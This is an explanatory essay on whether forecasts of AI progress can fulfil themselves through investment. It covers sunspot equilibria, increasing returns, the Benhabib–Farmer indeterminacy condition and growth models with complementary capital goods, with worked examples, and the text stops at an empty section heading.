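# Self-fulfilling expectations of technological progress: investment, increasing returns and AI

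## How a forecast of progress could make itself true

A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief that comes true because people act on it, and that would not have come true had they believed otherwise. The usual example is a run on a sound bank. The same can happen with technology when investors who expect an industry to advance quickly put money into it, and the money pays for some of the advance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and so may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

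Few people would dispute that a forecast can affect progress by changing investment. The size of the effect is harder to establish. A forecast that doubles investment but raises progress by only a tenth has influenced the future without making itself true.

### The loop, step by step

A forecast that AI systems will soon do a large share of office work first changes what investors expect a data centre or an AI company to earn. This changes its market value before the technology itself has changed. Economists often track this step with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a data centre costs $10 billion to build and the market values an identical one at $13 billion, q is 1.3 and building another looks profitable.

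Higher expected returns then lead firms to order chips and hire researchers, and lead some students to pick machine learning over chemistry. They have to choose before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve, so the company must commit based on a revenue forecast (Fortune, 2026). If it bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. He said the company could not buy on that scale, though he wondered whether its tenfold annual growth might continue. Because firms fear bankruptcy, investment rises with the forecast by less than it would if everyone trusted the forecast, which weakens the loop.

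The money and people then have to produce progress. Part of AI progress is rising algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. By one simple measure, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, which is a 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. Returns to research are the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the percentage growth in research effort, over the long run. If effort grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, returns to research are 1.5.

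Whether a forecast of progress makes itself true depends partly on how one firm's investment affects other firms. An externality, or spillover, is an effect of one firm's activity on others for which nobody pays, as when a laboratory publishes a training method and its rivals use it for free. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a parameter that lowers the return firms perceive on research, since they capture only a fraction of its benefits. Strategic complementarity means that more investment by others raises the return on one's own. For example, designing chips for AI software becomes more profitable as more firms write it. The opposite is strategic substitution, as when rivals bid up the wages of the same few researchers. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish spillovers from complementarity, since a laboratory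 that can copy its rivals' discoveries gains from their research but may do less of its own as a result.

Spillovers can also give an industry increasing returns to scale, meaning that raising all inputs by 1% raises output by more than 1%. For example, an industry might double its engineers and machines and get two and a half times the output, even if no single firm in it has increasing returns.

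Finally, progress changes the returns that investors earn. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) separates expected productivity, which supports valuations and construction, from realised productivity, the value that AI systems generate in use. If realised productivity lags behind expected productivity, debts and financial exposure build up. Even when the technology arrives on time, competition may pass the gains to customers, so that investors who forecast the progress correctly still lose money. That leaves less profit to help pay for the next round of investment.

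An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any one link weakens the whole loop. If a 1% higher forecast raises investment by 1.5%, and 1% more investment raises progress by 0.4%, the loop from forecast to progress has a strength of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

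Cunningham and colleagues mainly study a different loop, in which AI systems help to improve AI. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress speeds up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay constant. A laboratory that froze its hiring and chip purchases but still improved its models faster each year would be an example. That could happen without any optimism. The expectations loop works by changing the inputs that this definition holds constant, so evidence for one loop is not automatically evidence for the other.

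### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the originally false belief come true. He illustrates it with an invented bank in 1932, which is solvent but rumoured not to be. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. In a footnote he also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. An example would be a forecast of a chip shortage that prompts manufacturers to build enough factories to prevent it.

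The belief that the bank would fail may not have been false before the queue formed, since that depends on what the other depositors were going to do. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore speaks of "false or arbitrary" beliefs and emphasizes the counterfactual that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. When a belief merely follows reality, as when a teacher expects a student to do well after noticing that the student is gifted, changing the belief would not change the outcome.

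Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief only reflected the facts. Economists usually drop this condition. Shell (2007) recounts in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that in the standard model of bank runs, a run and no run are both possible once people have made their deposits. A depositor who knows the bank is sound should still join the queue if everyone else is in it. Similarly, an investor who thinks a boom rests on opinion could still have reason to invest if everyone else is investing.

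### Two invented economies

Let e be the progress people expect over the coming year, in per cent, and g the progress that results. A forecast is self-consistent when g = e. This is a simple case of a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a forecast and the forecast is right on average. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) describes the version economists use for products whose value grows with the number of users. If people join a messaging service because they expect it to have a million members, and a million join, their expectation was an equilibrium.

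In the first economy, g = 10 + 0.6e, where g is actual progress and e is expected progress, both in percent. Progress is 10% even if people expect none, and each point of expected progress adds 0.6 of a point. In the second, g = 10 + 40e⁴/(e⁴ + 30⁴), which is an S-shaped curve. When people expect little progress, a small rise in expectations has little effect. Around 30%, many projects become worthwhile together, and each makes the others more worthwhile. At higher expectations the effect tapers off, perhaps because engineers and building sites run short.

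| Expected progress (%) | Result, straight-line economy (%) | Result, S-shaped economy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 22 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 28 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 34 | 40.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 45.4 |

The straight-line economy has one self-consistent forecast. Setting g equal to e gives 0.4e = 10, so e = 25. Suppose investors become 5 points more optimistic for no good reason and expect 30. Progress is then 28, which is 3 points higher than it would have been without their optimism but 2 points lower than they expected. If they expect 28 the next year, progress is 26.8. If they continue to expect the previous year's result, it is about 26.1 the year after and keeps falling towards 25. This effect is amplification, in which a belief raises investment and progress, but not by enough to make the belief fully correct.

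Amplification can still be large. If a better chip raises the constant from 10 to 11, the self-consistent forecast rises by 2.5 points, from 25 to 27.5. The multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.6), where 0.6 is the slope of the response. Cooper and John derive the same formula for a general game with strategic complementarity.

The S-shaped economy has three self-consistent forecasts, at about 10.6, 30 and 41.3. It therefore has multiple equilibria, meaning that several self-consistent outcomes are possible from the same starting point, with the same technology and preferences. Whether progress is slow or fast depends on which people expect.

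Forecasts of 10.6 and 30 can both come true only if actual progress responds more than one-for-one to expected progress somewhere between them. The forecasts differ by 19.4 points, so actual progress must also differ by 19.4 points, which makes the average response over that stretch exactly one-for-one. At 10.6, an extra point of expected progress adds only about 0.23 of a point to actual progress, so the response must be stronger further up. In this economy, it exceeds one-for-one between roughly 19 and 36. If it stayed below one-for-one everywhere, results would fall further behind as forecasts rose beyond the first equilibrium, and would never catch up.

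A steep stretch is necessary for more than one self-consistent forecast, but not sufficient, as Cooper and John note. Lowering the constant from 10 to 5 leaves the curve just as steep, but only one self-consistent forecast remains, at about 5. Angeletos (2004), in the MIT lecture notes *Complementarities and Coordination*, calls complementarity weak if the response stays below one-for-one and strong if it exceeds one-for-one somewhere.

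The middle equilibrium, a forecast of 30, is unstable. Near it, each extra point of expectation adds 1.33 points of progress, so small mistakes grow. If people expect 32, they get 32.6, then 33.3, and progress keeps rising until it reaches 41.3. If they expect 28, they get 27.3, then 26.2, then 24.7, and progress keeps falling until it reaches 10.6. Near 10.6 and 41.3, each extra point of expectation adds only about 0.23 and 0.66 points respectively, so mistakes shrink. All of this assumes that people expect next year what they got this year, which is plausible, but the equations do not require it.

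A temporary push can have permanent effects in such an economy. Teaching slides from Reed College compare this to priming a pump. Suppose the S-shaped economy sits at 10.6 and a government programme adds 5 points of progress a year. After eight years, progress reaches 31.9. If the programme stops then, progress still climbs to 41.3 without help, but if it stops after seven years, at 27.7, progress falls back.

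In that story, though, people extrapolate from the past, so each starting point leads to only one path. The economy has multiple steady states, or long-run resting points, and the starting point may determine which one it reaches. Multiple equilibria in the strict sense require that people could switch to a new shared forecast and be right. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2014), in *Coordinating Business Cycles*, show that a model can have multiple steady states without multiple equilibria. Their model has multiple equilibria when firms have complete information. With incomplete information, it has a single equilibrium and two stable steady states, and an economy can stay trapped in the bad one after a large shock.

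Indeterminacy means that a whole range of equilibrium paths is possible from one starting point, so fundamentals do not determine the outcome. Paper money is the simplest example, because what a banknote buys today depends on what people think it will buy tomorrow. Shell describes a model of this kind in which a continuum of initial price levels is consistent with rational expectations.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

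At least four different things could be happening when optimism rises, investment increases, and progress speeds up or appears to.

| Case | If people had believed otherwise | Did the forecast come true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anticipation of news | Much the same progress | Yes | A discovery brings progress of 25% whatever people expect, and they expect 25% |
| Amplification | Somewhat less progress | Not in full | People expect 30% instead of 25% and get 28% |
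| Self-fulfilling choice among equilibria | Different progress, and the other forecast would have come true too | Yes | People expect 41.3% and get it, but could have expected 10.6% and got that |
| Plain forecasting error | Much the same progress | No | People expect 40% and get 10%, as they would have anyway |

Correct anticipation and self-fulfilment are the hardest to separate, since the forecast is right in both cases. Timing does not help much, because news of a real breakthrough moves share prices and hiring before any product exists, so belief comes before progress either way. A forecaster's record does not help much either. In the S-shaped economy, somebody who publicly predicts either 10.6 or 41.3 will be right if believed. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible even where predictions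 influence the outcome, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Economists have been less sure that a correct public forecast must exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that it may not, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A change in belief with no technical cause would settle whether a forecast made itself true. Biggs lists the available methods: experiments that manipulate beliefs, natural episodes in which the belief is known to have been false, and statistical tests of whether, for example, a bank's earlier finances already predicted its failure. All three are difficult, and a technology boom offers few clean opportunities to use them.

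Real episodes also combine the cases. In the straight-line economy, the better chip raises progress from 25 to 27.5. The chip directly adds one point and feedback adds the other 1.5, though everyone's forecast may have been correct throughout.

A forecast of progress can also simply be wrong. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes how that market collapsed once performance fell short of expectations. But a wrong forecast can look successful for some time. In an investment bubble, as Biggs explains, early investors receive high returns from later investors' money, so they seem to have been right. Charles Ponzi promised 50% in 45 days on a trading scheme he never tried to carry out. A rising share price can similarly reassure an AI company's backers without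 any model improving, so a high valuation is poor evidence that a forecast of progress has fulfilled itself.

### Sunspots, and what might play their part in a boom

If beliefs select among equilibria, something must coordinate those beliefs. Economists call it a sunspot. The term goes back to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist who tried to explain the business cycle by the sunspot cycle, since solar activity might physically affect harvests. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *They called it a sunspot*, David Cass and Karl Shell, working at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1970s, used the word instead for a random variable that represented arbitrary beliefs. Shell had remembered a conversation with the statistician Clive Granger, who was studying Jevons. In *Sunspot Equilibrium*, a set of conference slides, Shell (2015) apologised for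 a "totally unfair spoof of Jevons".

Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, call a variable intrinsic if it affects the fundamentals of an economy, such as its resources, its technology or people's preferences, and extrinsic if it doesn't. They say sunspots matter if at least one person's consumption depends on an extrinsic variable. In a sunspot equilibrium, an extrinsic variable changes outcomes because people expect it to.

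The model has two goods and two generations. Members of the older generation can insure each other against the sunspot signal before it appears, but members of the younger generation are born too late to do so. If everyone could trade in every market and agreed on the probabilities, sunspots would not matter, because cautious people would trade away a risk that serves no purpose. Because the younger generation cannot buy insurance, sunspots can matter even when everyone agrees on the odds and nobody makes a mistake.

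In the simplest examples, the signal selects at random among equilibria that would exist without it. People in the S-shaped economy might expect 41.3 when a coin lands heads and 10.6 when it lands tails, and be right each time. Cass and Shell also construct an economy that has only one equilibrium without sunspots but has a sunspot equilibrium as well, so finding that a curve crosses only once does not always rule sunspots out. Their example shows that rational people can respond to an irrelevant signal, but because the economy has no production, it does not show whether such a signal could affect investment and growth. To explain how it could, economists have mostly turned to increasing returns.

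In a technology boom, an extrinsic signal would be something that everyone notices but that carries no information about the technology. A stock index passing a round number might qualify, as might a celebrity's guess of when machines will match people. A new test result, an export ban or a cheaper chip would not, since each bears on what engineers can build. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Farmer and Bouchaud, 2020) models people who trade on an observable signal whose probability depends on public opinion. Such a signal is perhaps closer than a coin toss to how people experience a boom.

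Most real candidates for sunspots affect fundamentals as well as expectations. A large funding round, for example, signals confidence and also buys chips. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, began as an observation and became a plan for the whole industry; Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Shell offers a way to handle such cases, which is to treat a sunspot equilibrium as the limit of ordinary equilibria as the signal's effect on fundamentals shrinks towards zero. A signal that affects fundamentals can therefore still act like a sunspot if it moves investment and progress by far more than the information in it would warrant. If the S-shaped economy were passing through 29, an essay that raised expectations to 31 would eventually change annual progress by about 30 points, even if its author knew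 nothing about computers.

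## Theory: sunspot equilibria in an economy with increasing returns

Cass and Shell's model had no production, but Azariadis showed in 1981 that arbitrary beliefs can also produce cycles in a whole economy. People in his model live for two periods, however, so each period lasts about 30 years. Mino's *Sunspot-Driven Business Cycles* (2017) explains that this is why such models had little influence on empirical work on booms and recessions.

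Benhabib and Farmer (1994), in *Indeterminacy and Increasing Returns*, added increasing returns to scale to the standard growth model, in which households save, capital accumulates and beliefs normally have no independent effect. If returns increase strongly enough, optimism with no technical cause can raise employment, output and investment by enough to justify that optimism. Most of the debate since then has been about how strongly returns must increase, and whether they do so in any real economy.

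### Households and firms

The households in the model are identical and live forever. Each has utility log C − N^(1+χ)/(1+χ), where C is its consumption and N is the hours it works, and discounts future utility at a rate ρ. The slope of labour supply is χ. If consumption stays the same, a household will work 1% more only if its wage rises by χ%. At χ = 0, it will work any number of hours at the going wage. Households own the capital, K, which depreciates at a rate δ, and rent it to firms for a return r.

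A household that maximizes its utility follows two rules. It works until its wage equals C × N^χ, so the more it consumes, the higher the wage it wants for the same hours. It also chooses to have its consumption grow at the rate r − δ − ρ, so it postpones spending when the return on capital is high.

Each firm uses capital K and labour N to produce X × K^a × N^(1−a). The exponents sum to one, so a firm that doubles its capital and labour doubles its output. But X rises with the average capital and employment of all firms, and no firm takes account of its own small effect on that average. When all firms expand together, output follows Y = A × K^α × N^β, where α + β is greater than one and A is the level of technology. Christiano and Harrison (1996) study a close relative of this model in *Chaos, Sunspots, and Automatic Stabilizers* and acknowledge that they do not say where this externality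 comes from. One possibility is that suppliers and customers find each other more easily when business is brisk.

Benhabib and Farmer also built a version without externalities, in which firms with market power have increasing returns of their own. According to *The animal spirits hypothesis and the Benhabib-Farmer condition for indeterminacy* (Guerrazzi, 2011), the two versions behave in much the same way.

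### A burst of optimism

Suppose households come to expect higher wages for no good reason. They feel richer and consume more. Mino explains why their optimism is not self-fulfilling under constant returns. Households that consume more want to work less at any given wage, so employment falls and, with capital unchanged, output falls too. Higher consumption and lower output leave less for investment, so the economy ends up with less capital and lower incomes than it would otherwise have had.

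With increasing returns, employment can rise instead. Households still want a higher wage, but firms can pay it if they all hire at once, because each worker is more productive when employment is high everywhere. If output rises by more than consumption, investment also rises. The capital stock then grows and wages go up, which justifies the households' decision to spend more.

The table shows the size of the effects when optimism raises consumption by 0.1%. It uses annual values that Benhabib and Farmer chose in later work: a capital share of 0.3, depreciation of 10% and a discount rate of 5%. The labour supply curve is flat (χ = 0), and households keep following their saving rule after the initial burst. The figures come from a linear approximation around the economy's resting point.

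| Change from the resting point (%) | Constant returns | Returns to scale of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, at once | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Employment, at once | −0.33 | +0.83 |
| Output, at once | −0.23 | +0.93 |
| Investment, at once | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Capital after 2 years | −0.36 | +0.39 |
| Capital after 10 years | −11 | −0.02 |

Under constant returns, the capital stock shrinks to zero. Households that foresee this would not choose that path, so the burst of optimism cannot happen in equilibrium. With returns of 1.6, wages rise to 0.2% above their starting level within two years, and the economy then gradually returns to its starting point. The boom ends without any change in sentiment because the extra capital eventually reduces employment in this unusual labour market.

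Self-fulfilling expectations can also start with investors instead of shoppers, which is closer to how a technology boom looks. Benhabib and Farmer (1995), in *Indeterminacy and Sector-Specific Externalities*, ask whether faster accumulation of capital could raise the return on capital enough to justify the investment. More capital normally lowers the return. But if it also draws enough people into work, and increasing returns amplify what they produce, the return can rise, and those who invested early expecting a high return receive one.

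### The condition for indeterminacy

The algebra is short. In logarithms (small letters), the household's rule for work gives the labour supply curve

w = c + χn.

Firms pay workers their marginal product, which is (1 − a)Y/N. Substituting the economy-wide production function gives the labour demand curve

w = constant + αk + (β − 1)n.

Setting the two equal and solving for employment gives

n = (c − αk − constant) / (β − 1 − χ).

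Higher consumption therefore raises employment only if the denominator is positive, which requires **β − 1 > χ**. With employment on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical, the economy-wide labour demand curve must slope upward more steeply than the labour supply curve. This upward slope appears only when all firms hire together. A firm that hires alone gets less and less from each extra worker, so its own demand curve still slopes downward.

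This condition also determines how many paths the economy can follow. If β − 1 < χ, then for a given stock of capital only one starting level of consumption leads back to the resting point. Households that start with more run out of capital, and those that start with less accumulate capital they never use. If β − 1 > χ, every starting level near the resting point can lead back to it, so the equilibrium is indeterminate and a sunspot can select the path.

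The second requirement, that capital have a large enough externality, is easier to meet. Mino shows that if capital has no externality (α = a), departures from the resting point grow instead of dying out. In the example above, where β is 1.12, raising α from 0.3 to just over 0.312 would be enough to make them die out.

Unlike the S-shaped economy of the previous section, the Benhabib–Farmer economy has a single steady state, with infinitely many paths to it. A belief can therefore change the path and, for some years, living standards, but not the steady state the economy eventually reaches.

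To find the returns to scale that the condition requires, suppose that labour's share of income is 0.7 and that the externality raises the private exponents on capital (0.3) and labour (0.7) in the same proportion. Returns to scale are then β/0.7.

| Slope of labour supply, χ | β must exceed | Returns to scale must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.14 |

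The top row assumes χ = 0, which favours the theory. Economists justify this by assuming that people work either full hours or not at all, so employment can change a great deal with little change in wages, but Mino puts conventional estimates of χ at 0.5 or more. If the externality falls mostly on labour, the totals are somewhat lower, and Mino puts the minimum at about 1.4 for χ = 0 and 1.8 for χ = 0.5.

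### Business cycles made of beliefs

Farmer and Guo (1994) simulated the model. In the ordinary version, capital and technology together determine consumption, so only news about technology can surprise people. When the equilibrium is indeterminate, the model doesn't determine the difference between the consumption people expected and the consumption they choose. Farmer and Guo set this difference equal to random noise that averages zero. People in the simulation make mistakes, but they could not have predicted the direction of those mistakes, so their expectations are still rational.

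They then switched off the technology shocks. According to Mino, the economy driven only by noise reproduced actual business cycles about as well as the standard model, which is driven by technology shocks. This result was striking in 1994, but how much it proves is doubtful. Kamihigashi showed in 1996 that for any series of technology shocks in the standard model, some series of sunspots produces the same path in the other model, and vice versa. Guerrazzi concludes that we cannot tell from a path of output and investment alone which kind of economy produced it. This is the same problem of telling correct anticipation from self-fulfilment, which Kamihigashi's result establishes formally for these models.

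Christiano and Harrison are less pessimistic about testing, and argue that sunspot models restrict what the data can look like. In their model, the economy can also switch at random between regimes or behave chaotically, which an analysis confined to the neighbourhood of one resting point would miss. An income tax that rises with total employment removes all these fluctuations, because it takes away the high return that would have confirmed an optimistic belief.

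Since simulated data could not settle the matter, economists turned to the condition itself and asked whether returns to scale are really that high.

### What the estimates say

When Benhabib and Farmer wrote their first paper, the evidence seemed to support large increasing returns. Robert Hall had estimated returns to scale of roughly 1.5 in US industry, and several other studies found large externalities. Farmer and Guo even argued in 1995 that US data for 1929–1988 were consistent with an upward-sloping labour demand curve.

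Later estimates of returns to scale were lower. Hall had used value added, which is a firm's output minus the materials it buys. Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, showed that this measure gives biased results when competition is imperfect. Using total output instead, they found returns close to constant. Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, extended the work beyond manufacturing and again found roughly constant returns in a typical industry.

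The main exception is durable goods, such as machinery and vehicles. Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2001), in *Determinacy with Capital Adjustment Costs and Sector-Specific Externalities*, report that Basu and Fernald's estimates for durables go as high as 1.36. Even if the whole economy had returns to scale of 1.36, β would be 0.7 × 1.36 = 0.95, and the labour demand curve would still slope downward.

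Basu and Fernald found that estimated returns rise as one moves from single industries to the whole economy, which helps the theory a little. They attribute the rise to durable-goods industries, which have higher returns and expand most in a boom. Labour and capital shift towards these industries, raising the economy's productivity even if no firm has become more efficient. Basu and Fernald accept that a one-sector model sometimes needs the higher, "biased" figure because it cannot represent this shift in any other way. One could therefore still argue for returns of 1.1 or 1.2, but hardly for 1.8.

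Benhabib and Farmer conceded in their 1995 paper that newer estimates of increasing returns cast doubt on the earlier ones, and they looked for a model in which sunspot equilibria could arise with smaller increasing returns.

### Lowering the requirement

Their new model, published in 1996, has two sectors, one making consumption goods and the other capital goods. A firm's productivity depends on the output of its own sector. If everyone invests more this year, the capital-goods sector grows, becomes more productive and lowers its prices. When investment later returns to normal, capital goods become more expensive again, and anyone who bought them during the boom has made a capital gain. People who expect this gain therefore have a reason to invest, and their investment produces it. In Mino's account of their numerical examples, returns to scale of about 1.06 are enough to make such expectations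 self-fulfilling when labour supply is flat, and labour demand slopes downward as in ordinary models.

Wen (1998) kept a single sector but let firms run their machines harder at the cost of wearing them out sooner. When employment rises in a boom, firms also use their capital more intensively, so output responds more strongly to labour than β alone suggests. Suppose that running machines 10% harder increases wear by about 15%, and that α is 0.4. Then β is in effect multiplied by 1.36, so a β of 0.8 acts like one of 1.09. Returns to scale of 1.2 are therefore enough for self-fulfilling expectations, which is about the figure Mino gives. This again assumes flat labour supply. At χ = 0.5 the same arithmetic requires returns of 1.5, so the plausibility of Wen's model depends on its assumption about how readily people change their hours.

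Busato and Marchetti (2006), in *Skills, sunspots and cycles*, split labour into several types, each with its own externality. The equilibrium can then be indeterminate even if demand for each type slopes downward, as labour demand normally does. But the elasticities of output with respect to all types of labour must still add up to more than one, so the model does little to reduce the increasing returns required.

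Some later models do without increasing returns in production. In one by Liu and Wang (2014), firms borrow against their own market value, and the limits on borrowing affect the productivity of the whole economy by determining which firms can operate. Mino reports that the equilibrium in this model can be indeterminate even though no firm's production has increasing returns. The model may describe a stock-market boom more naturally than externalities between employers do, since a high valuation helps to pay for the activity that supports it.

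### Adjustment costs

The two-sector model's empirical requirements are the easiest to meet, but it depends on firms being able to change their investment freely. Herrendorf and Valentinyi added a well-documented kind of cost, the cost of changing the mix of new capital goods between those for consumer industries and those for making more capital.

Without the cost, returns between 1.064 and 1.176 in the capital-goods sector produce indeterminacy at the annual values used earlier. Any cost, however small, eliminates that range. Indeterminacy then requires labour demand in the capital-goods sector to slope upward, which restores the old threshold of 1.43 if labour's share is 0.7, or 1.51 if it is 0.66. With costs of the size estimated from US data, the economy has a single equilibrium path near its resting point for all returns up to 1.48.

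The reason is that investors can collect the capital gains only if the economy can shift quickly and cheaply between kinds of capital. With an adjustment cost, the price of each kind depends on how much of it firms are making, and prices no longer move in a way that rewards the shift.

Herrendorf and Valentinyi found that this result held when they varied their other assumptions widely. But it applies only near the steady state, and they did not test Wen's model of variable capital use. Adjustment costs also do less damage to the original one-sector model. Other authors found that these costs raise the increasing returns the model needs, but that even the smallest cost does not cause a sudden jump. The one-sector mechanism is therefore more robust to adjustment costs, but it needs a degree of increasing returns that hardly anyone now considers realistic.

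### Preferences

In the one-sector model, self-fulfilling optimism requires that households want to work less when they feel richer. Mino shows this with preferences under which hours worked depend only on the wage, not on consumption. The equilibrium path near the steady state is then unique even if β − 1 exceeds χ. Jaimovich (2008) considers intermediate cases and finds that when the effect of wealth on work is close to zero, no degree of returns to scale up to 2 produces indeterminacy. Indeterminacy can still arise in two-sector models.

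Bennett and Farmer (2000) tried to support the theory by changing its assumptions about preferences. If hours worked and consumption affect each other's value to the household in the right way, the labour supply curve can slope downward, and much smaller increasing returns are sufficient for sunspot equilibria. Hintermaier (2003) pointed out that this works only if preferences violate concavity, a standard assumption which implies that people prefer an average of two bundles to either extreme.

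### Technology that does not respond

The model also gives strange results when technology actually improves or people correctly expect it to. Better technology raises the constant in the employment equation above. When the denominator is positive, this lowers employment, even though a baseless rumour raises it. Guerrazzi notes that modellers usually hold technology fixed to avoid this. Guo and colleagues (2012), whose work Mino summarises, studied news that technology will improve later. When returns were strong enough to make labour demand steeper than labour supply, the news reduced hours, output and investment. In actual technology booms, investors invest more. An economy that satisfies the condition for sunspots is therefore a poor model of how people respond to a correct forecast of progress.

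Nothing that households or firms do in the basic model changes A, the level of technology. In the version with externalities, long-run growth comes from productivity improvements that originate outside the model. Measured productivity can still rise during a boom. In the example with returns of 1.6, output rises by 0.93% at once while employment rises by 0.83%. A standard calculation multiplies the rise in employment by labour's share of 0.7, subtracts the result from the rise in output and attributes the remaining 0.35% to better technology. But technology has not changed, and the measured gain disappears when employment falls back. A rise in measured productivity during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence that the boom has produced technical progress.

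Benhabib and Farmer's version with market power allows endogenous growth because capital remains productive enough as it accumulates. Christiano and Harrison's model does too, and in it beliefs can change the growth rate. But their model assumes that output is proportional to capital and to the square of employment, implying returns to scale of 3, and its growth comes from accumulating more of the same capital. A forecast of technical progress can be self-fulfilling only if technology depends on investment, as in growth models where investment brings new kinds of capital goods into use.

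## Theory: complementary investments, and when expectations outweigh history

In Benhabib and Farmer's basic model, optimism can raise employment and investment for some years but does not change technology. In *Growth Cycles* (Evans, Honkapohja and Romer, 1996), firms also invent more when they expect fast growth. Growth is therefore fast or slow depending on what people expect, and their expectations prove correct.

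The key assumption is that different kinds of capital goods are complements, so having more of one raises the productivity of the others. Evans and colleagues give the examples of dump trucks and front-end loaders, and of personal computers, laser printers and digital networks. A firm considering whether to design a new printer will sell more printers if other firms are about to release better computers. If it expects those firms not to invest, it has a reason not to invest either.

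### Two growth rates from the same technology

The economy has a fixed supply of labour and many kinds of machine. A firm that wants to sell a new kind must first pay a one-off design cost. A patent then gives it a monopoly on that kind, and each machine costs the same to build as the last. Many firms do this, and each is too small to affect the market as a whole. Economists call this monopolistic competition. New firms keep entering until the profits they expect, discounted at the interest rate, just cover the design cost.

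Two curves determine growth and the interest rate. One comes from households, whose consumption grows each year by the factor

g = [d(1 + r)]^(1/σ),

where r is the interest rate, d is the weight they put on next year's utility relative to this year's, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. A factor of 1.02 means growth of 2%. Since a higher interest rate goes with faster growth, this curve slopes upward.

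The other curve comes from inventors. Suppose a design costs $100 million and earns $3 million in its first year. If its profits grow by 2% a year, it breaks even at an interest rate of 5%. If the economy grows faster and new complementary machines raise profit growth to 3%, it breaks even at 6%. Inventors compete for funds, so the interest rate rises when they expect fast growth, and this curve slopes upward as well. Without complementarity, the curve would be flat, because an inventor's sales would not depend on what others invented.

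With complementarity alone, the two upward-sloping curves can cross twice, but people who learn from experience would drift away from the faster of the two growth rates. Evans and colleagues therefore add an opposing force by assuming that capital goods become more expensive to make as the economy devotes more of its output to investment. The curves can then cross three times, at slow, middling and fast growth. The S-shaped economy described earlier also had three self-consistent forecasts, but this model explains where they come from.

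Each new design must also cost more than the last, by exactly enough to offset the growing rewards for invention. Growth would keep speeding up if costs rose more slowly than that, and keep slowing down if they rose faster. Evans and colleagues impose this restriction to solve for constant growth rates, and argue that a less restrictive model would allow at least as many kinds of behaviour.

### Switching between fast and slow growth

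In their numerical example, capital goods are worth 2.5 units of consumption when people expect fast growth to last forever, and 1.1 when they expect slow growth to last forever. Owners of capital would therefore lose 56% of its value in a switch from fast to slow growth. People who knew this could happen would save and invest differently from people who expected one growth rate to last forever, so one cannot simply let the economy jump between the two rates.

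Evans and colleagues instead add a sunspot. They suggest picturing it as a traffic light on top of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, because they have in mind monetary policy changes whose direct effects are small. Everyone invests for fast growth when the light is green and for slow growth when it is red. Everyone knows the light has a 5% chance of changing each year, so each colour lasts 20 years on average.

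| | Slow, forever | Fast, forever | Slow, may switch | Fast, may switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total capital (% a year) | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Interest rate (%) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Price of capital goods | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.44 | 1.57 |

When people take into account that the light can change, owners of capital lose only about 8% when it turns from green to red. Growth still differs greatly between the two states. Households consume 88% of their income under a green light and 98% under a red one. The light also affects invention, with the number of designs growing by about 0.7% a year under green and 0.1% under red. After 20 years of green, total capital, which includes past spending on designs, would be about twice as large as after 20 years of red.

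To forecast correctly, people need to know only the growth and interest rates that go with each colour, which they can learn from experience. Under the simplest learning rule, a household expects the average of the interest rates it has seen under that colour. It saves accordingly, firms assume that households will go on saving in this way, and a new interest rate results. As in the S-shaped economy, only the middle equilibrium is unstable. Evans and colleagues prove that if slow and fast growth are both stable under learning, and the light changes rarely enough, an equilibrium in which the economy switches between them exists and is also stable.

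They adopted this test because other theories of self-fulfilling beliefs had failed it. In the simplest model of paper money, for example, people who adjust their forecasts in this way move away from the indeterminate equilibrium. But stability under learning explains only how people could keep following the light, not why they started. Evans and colleagues suggest they started because the signal once had a small effect of its own.

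### Do increasing returns matter here?

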